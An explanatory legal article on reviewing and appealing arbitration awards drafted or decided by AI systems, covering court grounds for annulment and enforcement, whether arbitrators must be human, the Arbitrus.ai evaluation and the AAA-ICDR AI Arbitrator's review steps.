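# Human review of arbitration awards made by AI systems, and appeals against them

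## What an AI-made award is and how arbitration awards are normally reviewed

Arbitration is a private way to settle a legal dispute. The parties agree to take the dispute to a person or panel of their choice instead of a state court, and to accept the ruling, called the award, as binding. Horst Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis, in *What is an Arbitration?*, describe it as the preferred method for parties who need a binding decision but do not want to go to court.

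AI systems have begun to write arbitration awards. An AI-made award is one that an AI system wrote, whether a human arbitrator then reviewed and signed it or no human took part in the decision. Reviewing such an award is awkward because the law gives a losing party few ways to challenge an award in court for being wrong, and lawmakers set those limits with human arbitrators in mind.

### From the agreement to the court

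An arbitration begins with an agreement, usually a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute. The clause in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013) is typical. A paediatrician and a health insurer had agreed not to sue each other over their contract and to have a single arbitrator in New Jersey hear every dispute. If one party sues anyway, the other can ask the court to send the case to arbitration. In most cross-border cases, courts do so under a treaty called the New York Convention (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 1958). A court may keep the case only if the agreement is void, inoperative or impossible to perform.

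The parties also shape the tribunal (the arbitrator or panel). In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall Street Associates, L. L. C. v. Mattel, Inc* (2008), Justice David Souter wrote that they may settle by contract how arbitrators are chosen, what qualifications they need, which issues they decide, and what procedure and law they follow. Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on the Model Law, a template that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. Under the Model Law, the arbitrator must treat the parties equally, give each a full opportunity to present its case, and decide by the law they chose and the terms of their contract. The arbitrator may decide by a personal sense of fairness only if the parties have expressly allowed it.

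The award must be in writing, with a date, a place and the arbitrator's signature. It must give reasons unless the parties have agreed to do without them. Once the final award is issued, the arbitrator can correct, explain or add to it in limited ways but cannot reconsider who should have won. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a party has thirty days to ask for the correction of an arithmetic or typing error, or for an additional award on an overlooked claim. The arbitrator may explain an unclear passage if the parties have agreed to allow such requests.

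Many losing parties pay. If one does not, the winner can ask a court for enforcement, an order that gives the award the force of a judgment. The winner submits the award and the arbitration agreement. Under Article III of the treaty text published by the Centre for International Law, the court must then enforce the award unless one of a short list of objections applies. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court similarly "must" confirm an award unless there is a listed reason to cancel or correct it.

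### Degrees of automation

AI can play a smaller or larger part in this process. In its smallest role, it is a research aid. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, gives the usual examples of calculating procedural timetables, searching for legal authorities and summarising long case files. The arbitrator still weighs the evidence, makes the decision and writes the award, so the result is an ordinary human award.

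For an AI-drafted award, an AI system writes the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm, the AAA-ICDR, offer an AI Arbitrator that works this way. For a fully automated award, no human decides the dispute or signs the award. Arbitrus.ai offers to decide disputes this way. Eidenmüller and Varesis argued during the COVID-19 pandemic, before such services existed, that the law should permit fully automated arbitration once it became feasible. They saw nothing in the concept of arbitration that requires human control or even human input.

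It is hard to tell from outside whether an arbitrator used AI as a research aid or had it draft the award, because the arbitrator signs the award in both cases. A second article on Mondaq distinguishes uses of AI by whether the arbitrator decided the case first. An arbitrator who has already reached findings of fact and conclusions of law, and then uses AI to put them into prose, is in a fairly strong position. But one who gives an AI system the record, asks for a ruling and adds little independent analysis invites the objection that someone or something else decided the case. The finished award may not show which of these happened.

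### Three activities that go by the name of review

The earliest review happens before the award is issued. The arbitrator who will sign it, or a colleague or staff member at the institution running the case, checks the draft against the case file. The draft is not yet binding, so the arbitrator can still change any part of it, including the result.

Once an award has been issued, a court may review it in two ways, by annulling it or by refusing to enforce it. Annulment, also called setting aside or, in the United States, vacatur, cancels the award. Only a court in the country where the arbitration legally took place can annul an award, and under UNCITRAL's Model Law the loser must apply within three months of receiving it. To seek refusal of enforcement, the loser waits until the winner asks a court to enforce the award, in whatever country the loser has assets, and then objects. A refusal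 blocks the award only in that country, while an annulment gives courts elsewhere a reason to refuse enforcement too. If an application for annulment is pending, a court in another country may adjourn its decision on enforcement and order the loser to provide security.

In a merits appeal, the reviewer decides whether the award is right on the facts or the law. The reviewer may defer heavily to the first decision or decide afresh, and lawyers call this degree of deference the standard of review. The Model Law gives no right to a merits appeal in court, but UNCITRAL's secretariat notes that parties may agree on an appeal to a second arbitral tribunal, which is common in certain commodity trades. Some arbitral institutions now publish optional appeal rules.

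### The grounds on which a court may intervene

Three texts govern much of the review of arbitration awards. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, in Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024), sets out when a federal court may annul an award. Article 34 of the Model Law does the same for countries that have enacted it, and Article V of the New York Convention governs refusal of enforcement. The grounds in Article 34 and Article V are nearly identical because the drafters of the Model Law took theirs from the Convention. The American list dates from 1925 and focuses more on the arbitrator's conduct.

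| Complaint | Section 10, US Act | Article 34, Model Law | Article V, New York Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| A party had no proper notice or could not present its case | Partly: refusal to postpone a hearing for good cause, refusal to hear material evidence, other misbehaviour that harmed a party's rights | Yes | Yes |
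| The award decides matters that the parties did not submit | Yes, as an excess of powers | Yes | Yes |
| The tribunal or the procedure was not what the parties had agreed | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Corruption, fraud or undue means, or evident partiality in an arbitrator | Yes | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
| The award is too defective to be final and definite | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
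| The award is not yet binding, or a court at home has annulled or suspended it | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| The law does not allow arbitration of this kind of dispute | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| The award conflicts with the country's public policy | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The losing party has the burden of proof for most of these complaints. In its guide for judges, the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) describes this burden and the exhaustiveness of the list as key features of the New York Convention. A court may raise only the last two complaints in the table on its own initiative.

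Judges read "public policy" narrowly, so it doesn't cover every bad award. UNCITRAL's secretariat explains it as serious departures from fundamental notions of procedural justice. Each country has its own public policy, so a court can refuse to enforce a foreign award that was upheld in the country where it was made.

An award may survive even when a party proves a ground for annulling it. A court that applies the Model Law may pause the annulment case so that the arbitrators can fix the defect, and an American court may send the dispute back for a rehearing if the time the parties allowed for an award has not run out. American courts can also correct an evident miscalculation, a mistaken description of a person or thing, or a flaw of form that does not affect the merits.

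### Why an ordinary mistake is not a ground

No row of the table covers an arbitrator who misreads the contract, applies the wrong rule of law or believes the wrong witness. The omission is deliberate, and two American cases show how far judges will go in upholding awards despite such errors.

The *Hall Street* case began with a polluted well. Mattel, a tenant, had promised to cover its landlord's costs if it broke environmental laws, and an arbitrator decided that a state law on drinking water was not the kind of environmental law the promise covered. The parties' arbitration agreement, which a federal court had approved, required the court to annul any award that rested on an error of law. The court found such an error and annulled the award, and the arbitrator then ruled for the landlord. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause could not have that effect under the Federal Arbitration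 Act, because the grounds in the Act are exclusive and parties cannot add to them by contract. Three of the nine Justices dissented, and the majority left open whether a party might enforce such an agreement by some route outside the Act. The Act's grounds address what the Court called "egregious departures from the parties' agreed-upon arbitration", as quoted in *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards*, a note on the case by the law firm WilmerHale.

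In *Oxford Health*, the arbitrator read a paediatrician's contract with an insurer as allowing him to bring a claim on behalf of a class of doctors, although the arbitration clause didn't mention class proceedings. The insurer argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let his ruling stand. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even a "grave error" is not enough to overturn an award, and that a judge may ask only whether the arbitrator interpreted the contract at all. Two Justices added that they would have had little trouble finding the arbitrator wrong if they had been free to decide the question themselves. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which it had annulled an award because the parties had stipulated that they had no agreement on class arbitration, so the arbitrators had nothing to interpret and had imposed their own view of good policy.

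Judges and drafters defend this rule with two arguments. The first, based on consent, is that the parties bargained for this arbitrator's reading of their contract, so a judge who substitutes a better reading deprives them of what they agreed to. The second, based on speed, is that arbitration would become only a first step before a lawsuit if losers could bring full appeals on law and evidence. UNCITRAL's secretariat relies on both when it says that parties to an arbitration agreement have made a conscious decision to exclude the courts and to prefer finality. The rule can leave the losing party bound by a bad award, a risk Justice Kagan called "the price of agreeing to arbitration".

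### A narrow review built around a human arbitrator

The argument from speed applies to awards made by AI as well as to those made by people. If anything, it is stronger for AI awards, because a cheap, quick award loses most of its advantage if a year of litigation follows.

The argument from consent is harder to apply to AI-made awards. Eidenmüller and Varesis observe that modern arbitration developed in the twentieth century, when only humans could feasibly serve as arbitrators. Parties chose a person for expertise or reputation and accepted in advance that this person might err. If an arbitrator has an AI system decide the case and signs the output without telling the parties, they receive a reading of their contract that they never agreed to accept. A party who knowingly agreed to a fully automated award is in a weaker position to object, because it accepted the machine's reading. On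 the consent argument alone, a fully automated award can therefore have a stronger claim to finality than one signed by a human arbitrator, provided the parties' agreement was informed and free. Such agreement is easier to assume between two large companies than between a company and a customer who clicked through its terms.

The *Oxford Health* test is also hard to apply to an AI-drafted award. The test asks whether the arbitrator interpreted the contract "at all", which made sense in that case because the arbitrator had twice given written reasons. If an AI drafted the award, one lawyer can argue that it must stand because the text interprets the contract on its face, and another can reply that no one the parties appointed did any interpreting. The U.S. Supreme Court had no reason to address this point in 2013.

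According to Mondaq's account of *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an April 2026 Québec court case, the losing side had strong evidence that an AI tool had drafted the award, which relied on legal authorities that did not exist. The judge declined to examine whether the arbitrator's legal reasoning was correct, but accepted the objection that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The invented authorities therefore counted as evidence about who had decided the case, but the court could not review the legal error itself.

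For most AI-made awards, it is therefore very important to catch mistakes before the award is issued. The other Mondaq article explains that under several sets of American Arbitration Association rules, an arbitrator who corrects an award may not decide the merits again, and a party who suspects that AI distorted the outcome may have little recourse except annulment. If the AI misreads a clause and the human who signs the award misses the error, a court will usually not correct it.

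### The choices in designing a review

Anyone designing a review process for AI-made awards must first settle whether a human has to make the decision. That depends largely on the non-delegation rule, which bars an appointed arbitrator from handing the decision to anyone or anything else. If a human will sign an AI draft, the designer must then specify how that person checks it and account for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The designer also needs a way to find results that are unfair or absurd even though the draft is accurate on every point. A result is absurd if it follows from the rules as written but no reasonable person would think the rules were meant to produce it.

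Once an AI system has issued an award, the parties need to know which of the courts' grounds for review cover the system's failings. Parties who want protection against plain error have to arrange an appeal on the merits and choose who hears it and under what standard of review. A second AI system would be the cheapest option, but different systems may make the same mistakes on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the award is correct than it seems. Whoever designs the appeal process must also decide where review ends, because each reviewer's ruling could itself be reviewed.

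## Deciding whether a human must make the award

Two parties can agree to let an AI system decide their dispute, and if both accept the result they never need a court. If the loser refuses to pay, however, the winner needs a court to enforce the award. In Part I of *The Silicon Arbiter*, David Evans (2026), a Boston lawyer, compares such an agreement to a coin toss, which people may use to settle a quarrel but which a court will not necessarily enforce. He concludes that American courts cannot enforce a fully automated award under the Federal Arbitration Act, though several law professors disagree. He cites no court decision on such an award, so for now the disagreement is between scholars, and a party that agrees to fully automated arbitration takes a risk it would not take with a human arbitrator.

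### The argument from consent

The case for fully automated awards rests on arbitration being a matter of contract. *Don't Kill the Baby!* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues that an AI system can serve as arbitrator whenever both sides agree to it. Under section 2 of the Act, an agreement to arbitrate is valid and enforceable unless a general rule of contract law defeats it, and the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly told lower courts to enforce such agreements according to their terms. Broyde and Mei quote Judge Richard Posner's remark that parties may choose any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". Parties already choose unusual procedures, such as desk arbitration, in which the arbitrator decides on documents alone, and baseball arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's final figure.

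The Act also does not define "arbitrator", which supporters of AI arbitrators read as leaving parties room to choose one. Imre Szalai, a law professor whom Evans answers in Part II of *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026), thinks the Act is flexible enough to include AI. He relies on its history: merchants' organisations drafted it to get efficient dispute resolution, and business leaders testified for it before Congress in 1924. Dimitrios Ioannidis argued in 2022 that federal law does not prohibit AI arbitrators and that the parties' choice should decide. Eidenmüller and Varesis reach a similar conclusion from the concept of arbitration.

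This argument is weak where it moves from the choice of procedure to the choice of decision-maker. A party that gives up a hearing still has an arbitrator, and the court cases that Broyde and Mei cite on shortened procedures all involved human arbitrators. Posner's mention of monkeys is the only part of his sentence about who decides, and he was openly unsure about it, so the remark is weak evidence for either side.

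Broyde and Mei also deny that fairness is a reason to refuse. They write that courts annul awards for misconduct, such as declining to consider relevant evidence, and that an AI system is incapable of misconduct. But this argument weakens their position. If the system overlooks a crucial document, the loser suffers the same harm as if a person had ignored it, yet on their account the loser cannot complain of misconduct.

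Their claim that AI decides more accurately than people needs similar care. It rests partly on an experiment in which 480 online participants tried to spot fake reviews. AI alone was right 86.3% of the time, people alone 54.6%, and people with AI help 74%. The researchers could score the answers because every review was either real or fake. There may be no agreed answer when an arbitrator has to decide whether someone acted in good faith. The experiment gives reason to doubt that adding a human always improves a decision, but it does not show that AI makes a better arbitrator.

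### The argument from the text of the Act

Evans begins with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the meaning of a statute is fixed at the time of enactment. The question is then what "arbitrator" meant in 1925. Black's Law Dictionary of 1910 defined an arbitrator as a "private, disinterested person" whom the parties choose to hear them and give judgment. Webster's dictionary of 1913 also defined the word as "a person". On this method, the parties cannot supply their own definition just because the statute lacks one, since a court must give the word its ordinary meaning at the time of enactment.

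Evans also cites section 7 of the Act, which lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them", a phrase that does not naturally describe sending testimony to a program. His main evidence is section 10, which lists the grounds for annulling an award. These include "evident partiality" and arbitrators who were "guilty of misconduct", and Evans argues that only a being capable of moral failure can be partial or guilty. If a court enforced fully automated awards anyway, the system's biases and invented facts would fall outside every ground on the list, which Evans calls the "vacatur gap".

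Evans answers the consent argument with the *Hall Street* case. He reasons that if parties cannot change section 10 by contract, they cannot change the meaning of "arbitrator" either. Parties who agree to follow an astrologer's ruling may be bound by their contract, but the ruling is still not an arbitration award.

In a related argument, *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, a lawyer's post on the blog Letters Blogatory, observes that arbitration works as a system only because courts enforce awards. Sophisticated companies would hardly put arbitration clauses in their contracts otherwise. An opponent of AI arbitrators therefore needs to show only that Congress never promised to enforce their awards, and doesn't have to stop anyone from using them.

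The blog first argues that an award needs an arbitrator at all, a step that is easy to miss. The body of section 9, which requires courts to enforce awards, does not mention an arbitrator, so someone could argue that an award doesn't need one. The author replies that the heading of section 9 is "Award of arbitrators", that section 5 provides for a single arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise, and that section 11 lets a court correct an award where "the arbitrators" decided something the parties had not submitted. He then argues that the arbitrator must be human. He bases this on the human weaknesses that section 10 lists, and deliberately avoids claiming that machines cannot reason or judge, since many people would dispute that.

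This makes the blog's version more durable than Evans's, because better models won't change what a word meant in 1925. Evans also argues that AI systems find statistical patterns without understanding what they read, but he limits several of these claims to "current" systems, so a new model could weaken them.

### Where the textual argument is weak

The gap Evans describes in section 10 is real for partiality and misconduct but narrower than he suggests. One ground covers awards "procured by" fraud, which a party can commit by submitting forged documents, whether a human or an AI system decides the case. Another covers arbitrators who exceeded their powers. A judge can test this by comparing the award with the issues the parties submitted, without asking what the arbitrator understood or intended.

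He also relies on a requirement in section 9 that arbitrators sign their awards, but section 9 has no such requirement. The signature that Letters Blogatory cites is the one section 7 requires on a witness summons.

Companies are a harder case because a general federal definition of "person" includes corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. A vendor might therefore offer itself as the arbitrator and describe its AI system as a tool. Evans replies that a company can arbitrate only through the people it appoints. That is plausible, but it assumes that a human must do the judging, which is the point in dispute.

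Two of Evans's supporting arguments add little. The first relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they find that it delegated a decision of great economic and political importance. Evans concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to government agencies, and a private contract between two companies is very different from a delegation by Congress. The second argument is constitutional. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing only because the judge kept the final decision. Evans infers that an AI system should not make the final decision on legal rights, but he accepts that the Constitution generally does not apply to private arbitration and that criminal defendants have rights that parties to an arbitration lack.

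The remaining case rests on the dictionary meaning, the provisions on witnesses and the grounds that refer to the arbitrator's own conduct. It is stronger than the case from consent before judges who read statutes by their original meaning, but it is not certain to succeed. Letters Blogatory declines to predict that the limits on party choice would win in court. Its author worked on a case about whether parties could contract around a treaty on serving court papers, and he suspects that the judges' wish to support arbitration affected the outcome.

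If Evans is right, the winner of a fully automated award could presumably still sue on the parties' contract, as on any other. But the loser could raise every defence that contract law allows, so the winner would not get the quick enforcement and narrow review that make arbitration attractive. Letters Blogatory leaves open whether the winner could use a state arbitration statute instead.

Both writers are much less concerned about AI-drafted awards. Evans thinks the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is acceptable because a qualified person reviews each draft and can reject it. He would not accept a review that only looks for obvious errors, and the non-delegation rule also suggests that such a review is not enough. He wants Congress to legislate for fully automated awards. His proposed law would require specific consent, understandable reasons, testing for bias and a named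 party responsible for the system. It would also add grounds for annulment, such as a malfunction, and might reserve some disputes for humans.

### Arbitrus.ai and its test

Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up, offers Arbitrus.ai as an arbitrator that needs no human. Its developers, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), claim in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They also give the example of a smaller dispute, worth less than $75,000, in which a human arbitrator charges $500 an hour for 21 hours, or $10,500. They say Arbitrus.ai can do the same work for half. That would save the parties about $5,000, and they would still pay their own lawyers.

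Each side submits a written brief. The system converts the briefs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and searches a database for court decisions with similar numbers. Several language models then rank the decisions, apply them to the facts and write an opinion. A supervising program sends back inadequate drafts. Separate machine-learning models choose the winner. The developers mention in a footnote that the system produces its result before its reasoning, so the written reasons may not explain why a party lost.

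To test the system, the developers had a language model write briefs for both sides in 100 short, invented disputes. Arbitrus.ai ruled on each, and people whom the paper calls only "human researchers" checked the rulings for invented facts or authorities, unresolved issues, and missing or irrelevant legal authorities. The only faults they found were two irrelevant authorities.

| Type of dispute | Claimant won | Respondent won |
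|---|---|---|
| Contract | 22 | 40 |
| Insurance | 2 | 10 |
| Intellectual property | 4 | 7 |
| Employment | 2 | 3 |
| Real estate | 0 | 3 |
| Corporate | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 34 | 66 |

None of these figures measures whether the right party won. The developers counted an authority as adequate even if it was not the best available, and wrote that finding the best answer would take considerably more research. They did not give the same cases to human arbitrators, so the test is not evidence that the system performs as well as a human arbitrator. They accept that respondents' high share of wins could indicate a structural bias, but think it more likely that respondents had the better legal arguments. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent view of who should have won.

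The sample rulings also raise doubts about the grading. In case 24, a factory owner claimed on its insurance after a fire, and the insurer relied on exclusions for poor maintenance and for wear and tear. Arbitrus.ai ruled for the insurer and cited *Palmrose v. Oregon Insurance Guaranty Association*, a decision about whether a state guarantee scheme covered the customers of an insolvent insurer. The graders did not mark the citation as irrelevant, although the decision has nothing to do with maintenance. In case 17, a builder claimed unpaid fees, and Arbitrus.ai ordered full payment. In support, it cited a decision in which a customer had withheld payment over alleged defects and the appeal court sent the dispute back because the facts were still contested.

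In Case 99, the briefs in the paper concern a technology licence, but the ruling decides a woman's health insurance claim. The mismatch may be a clerical error, but the ruling also finds for the insurer and then concludes that the insurer's refusal to pay "may not be entirely justified".

Even if the grading was perfect and the invented cases were a fair sample of real ones, the true rate of invented authorities could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, although the test found none in 100 rulings. For irrelevant authorities, the test found two in 100, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Real disputes are also harder than the test, in which the briefs contained every argument the system needed, nobody withheld evidence, and no witness's credibility had to be judged. The developers say future studies should use longer cases and parties who change their position or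 hide facts. The test dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

Arbitrus.ai also involved humans. Gandall and colleagues describe a person who checks the first several rulings for each new client, and an appeal to a human on very limited grounds. They planned to phase out both. They also write that the person checking rulings would have caught the two irrelevant authorities, so their confidence in the system depends partly on a check they planned to remove.

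Soon after the paper appeared, Letters Blogatory's *Yellow alert for arbitration* described Arbitrus.ai as a business that companies could apparently already hire. The post mentions no award in a real dispute. Parties can keep an arbitration confidential, so an award might stay unknown until someone takes it to court.

### Laws that require a human

Some countries have settled the question in their statutes. According to Evans, Portuguese law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person (a human being, not a company) with full legal capacity, and Article 1023 of the Dutch code of civil procedure contains a similar rule. France requires a natural person in domestic arbitration but lets parties appoint a company in international arbitration. This does not clearly permit AI arbitrators, because a company has legal personality and an AI system does not. Evans also cites a 2025 survey by Robert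 Walters of arbitration law in eleven jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Singapore and India, none of which clearly allowed a robot to act as arbitrator.

These rules can also affect whether an award is enforced in other countries. A Dutch court could annul a fully automated award made in the Netherlands, and courts elsewhere would then have a ground for refusing to enforce it. Parties who want such an award should therefore look first at the law of the place they choose as the arbitration's legal home.

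The European Union's AI Act instead classes AI systems used in the administration of justice as high-risk, which brings duties of human oversight, transparency and record-keeping. Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution at Radboud University, said in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) that an arbitration decided largely by AI would probably fall into this class. He also said that a tribunal that uses a general-purpose chatbot to research and apply the law might count as the "provider" of a high-risk system, which has heavier duties, even though the tribunal had no part in building the model.

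These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to an AI arbitrator. Data-protection law may separately give individuals a right to human review.

### Enforcement across borders

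The text of the New York Convention does not require a human arbitrator. Kluwer Arbitration Blog asked three specialists, Federico Ast, Sophie Nappert and Ortolani, whether courts could enforce AI-made awards under the Convention. Ast founded Kleros, a dispute resolution platform that uses AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Nappert is an independent arbitrator in London. A dash in the table means that the person gave no answer in the published debate.

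| Question | Ast | Nappert | Ortolani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a human make the award? | No. Consent and a fair procedure are what count. | Arguably yes, because people want to be ruled thoughtfully and not mechanically. | Not under the Convention, but some national laws require it. |
| What if a human signs an AI draft without weighing the case? | A court may refuse enforcement, because the parties did not get the judgment they were promised. | — | Refusal is possible in some countries, but the threshold is very high. |
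| Can an AI system write the reasons? | Yes, if they are sound. | Doubtful, because reasoning may require someone who knows something. | — |
| Is bias in the system a ground for refusal? | No. Better disclosure and the use of several models are the remedy. | Not in itself. | — |
| Does the parties' consent remove the risk? | Yes, if it is genuine, informed and given before the dispute. | Only for objections under Article V(1), not for public policy under Article V(2). | Not always. Consent may not cure a serious breach of the EU's AI Act. |

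Nappert's distinction is the most useful for someone drafting a clause. Article V(1) lets a losing party object that the procedure differed from the agreed one, but a party that clearly agreed to an AI decision can hardly object on that ground. Consent doesn't remove every objection, though. Private parties can't waive the public policy that Article V(2) protects. Article V(1) also lets a party object that the award was annulled in the country where it was made, and a contract clause will not stop a Dutch court from applying a mandatory Dutch rule. Nappert allows for this by making the parties' agreement subject to mandatory laws.

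None of the three wants to rewrite the Convention. Ortolani doubts that governments are willing to, and fears that some countries would be bound by the new text and others by the old one. He suggests a non-binding recommendation on how to read the existing text. Until courts rule, a company pursuing assets in several countries has to expect different answers in each.

### Consumers and employees

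Broyde and Mei argue from consent, defending the choice of "informed, reasonable, and sensible adults", but most consumers have made no such choice. Letters Blogatory quotes the reporters of a leading American study of consumer contract law, who thought it "practically impossible" for consumers to scrutinise the terms of the many standard contracts they sign. The Arbitrus.ai developers write that arbitration is largely designed so that the individual loses, and that with their product "you just lose faster and more transparently".

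David Horton, a law professor, addresses imposed AI arbitration in *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024). According to Evans's summary, Horton agrees that the Federal Arbitration Act covers only adjudication by a person, but he concludes that state law therefore applies instead, and each state may decide whether to permit robot arbitration.

Horton's reading matters to consumers because the Act can override state law. In *Perry v. Thomas* (1987), which Broyde and Mei cite, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act overrode a California statute that kept wage disputes out of arbitration. If the Act covers AI arbitrators, it could also override a state law that banned them from employment or consumer contracts. If it doesn't, a state could ban them or allow them only with safeguards. Broyde and Mei think the Act's power over state law should reassure parties who choose AI, but it would remove a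 possible protection for employees who had no real choice.

Even where the Act applies, a consumer can argue that the clause is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that no court should enforce it. The Act preserves this general rule of contract law. Gandall and colleagues accept that a clause fails if it does not provide a neutral arbitrator, but they answer that a robot cannot be partial and that any tampering would leave a trail in its code. However, they also describe training the system to suit a client's preferences, which is a reason to doubt its neutrality. Their example is insurers who would rather see rulings cite the wording of a policy than general legal rules. A policyholder might reasonably ask whether the insurer had influenced the training. The trail in the code would help only if a court ordered the company to disclose it.

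Potential savings for individuals are not enough to decide whether a human must make the award. Broyde and Mei estimate that AI could save a consumer about $4,625 in a case with a virtual hearing, but this figure includes a $500 hearing fee that they say the business pays. It also assumes that running the AI service costs nothing.

Evans would not treat a standard-form clause as consent to a fully automated award, and suggests that Congress might reserve employment discrimination and civil rights claims for human decision-makers. Letters Blogatory suggests that human-reviewed AI drafts may suit repetitive cases decided on documents, but makes an exception for consumer arbitration. For a company that deals with the public, the safer clause names a human arbitrator and offers a fully automated decision, if at all, only after a dispute has arisen and the customer can see what is at stake.

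The table shows what different parties can agree to under current law. The American entries and the one on the New York Convention are predictions based on scholars' arguments.

| Parties and place | AI-drafted award that a human reviews and signs | Fully automated award |
|---|---|---|
| Two well-advised companies, United States | Probably enforceable if the arbitrator exercises real judgment | They may agree to it and comply, but a court may refuse to enforce it |
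| A company and a consumer or employee under a standard form, United States | Probably enforceable on the same condition, unless the clause is unconscionable | The same doubt about enforcement, and a weaker claim to consent; state law may decide |
| Any parties, Portugal, the Netherlands or domestic arbitration in France | Compatible with the natural-person rule if the human really decides | Contrary to the natural-person rule and open to annulment |
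| Any parties, international arbitration in France | No natural-person rule stands in the way | Unclear, because an AI system has no legal personality |
| Any parties who need enforcement abroad under the New York Convention | Usually enforceable, with some risk if the signer did not weigh the case | Consent answers many objections but not public policy or mandatory law |
| Any parties whose arbitration falls under the EU's AI Act | High-risk duties may apply from 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties probably apply from the same date, and mandatory rules may bar full delegation |

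## Checking an AI draft before the award is issued

Courts seldom correct an award that misreads the contract, so the arbitrator who signs an AI draft is usually the last person who can correct the mistake. How well the arbitrator checks the draft depends on what they read, in what order and for how long. The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator is the best-documented example of a system with this kind of review. It opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone.

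### The steps of the AI Arbitrator

Both parties must agree to use the system. If the respondent declines, the case goes to the institution's ordinary arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant pays $2,500 to file, and a respondent pays the same for a counterclaim. The parties then exchange written submissions in rounds of ten business days.

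The table combines those rules with descriptions of the product from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page and *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

| Step | What the AI system does | What the parties do | What the human arbitrator sees and does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | Upload their documents and correct the summaries | Receives the material after the parties have checked it |
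| Case summary | Writes an account of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | Comment on it | Sees the summaries and the parties' comments |
| Structure | Summarises the key issues for decision | Take no part | Edits the issues and confirms the structure of the award |
| Analysis | Analyses each issue | Do not see the analysis | Gives feedback on each analysis, then turns to the amounts |
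| Draft | Writes an award with brief reasons | Do not see the draft | Approves, edits or rewrites any part |
| Signature | Notifies the parties | Receive the signed award | Signs |

By the time the draft appears, the arbitrator has worked through the system's account of the case, its list of issues and its analysis of each one. An omission from the list is harder to notice than a mistake in the text, because the draft will cover every issue on the list and look complete. Suppose a builder claims payment for extra work and the customer replies that the builder gave notice too late. If the list leaves out the issue of notice, the draft can pick the wrong winner even though it is coherent and its citations are accurate. The customer may spot the gap when commenting on the case summary, but neither party checks anything after that stage.

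The arbitrator also has little time. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the $2,500 fee covers both the institution's costs and the arbitrator's pay. The developers of Arbitrus.ai assumed a rate of $500 an hour for a human arbitrator. At that rate, the whole fee would pay for five hours of work.

The AI system selects the arbitrator from the institution's roster. A party may object on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, and the institution then replaces the arbitrator with another selected by the AI system. After the award is issued, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

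Software faults can weaken these steps. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, arbitrators could move on to the amounts before finishing the required feedback on the key issues, and the system could use an unfinished issue analysis to determine the award. The update fixed both faults, but others remained. One screen may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement, and the case summary may fail to appear. The association invites users who see these problems to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. The notes do not link any of the faults to an award, but an arbitrator who relied on the faulty screen could believe that the claimant had filed no position statement.

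### What the institution has published about results

Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA-ICDR built the system with QuantumBlack, a McKinsey company, and trained it on more than 1,500 of the AAA-ICDR's own construction awards. Construction lawyers and arbitrators then tested it repeatedly. Past awards are useful for learning how arbitrators structure and justify a decision, but they are a less reliable guide to the right result, because nobody re-decided those cases to find out which awards were mistaken.

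The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and resolves disputes 20–25% faster, but these figures predate the system's first award. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025 before the service opened, attributes savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time to "early testing". The product page now presents the same percentages as "early results" and applies them to commercial as well as construction cases, although its own Q&A ties them to construction disputes. Neither page explains how the AAA measured the savings.

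Few cases seem to have reached the system in its first months. *The surprising case for AI judges*, the introduction to a February 2026 podcast episode, reported one case on the docket. According to Quinn Emanuel, the system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. In late 2026, the product page does not state how many awards have been issued or how often arbitrators changed drafts.

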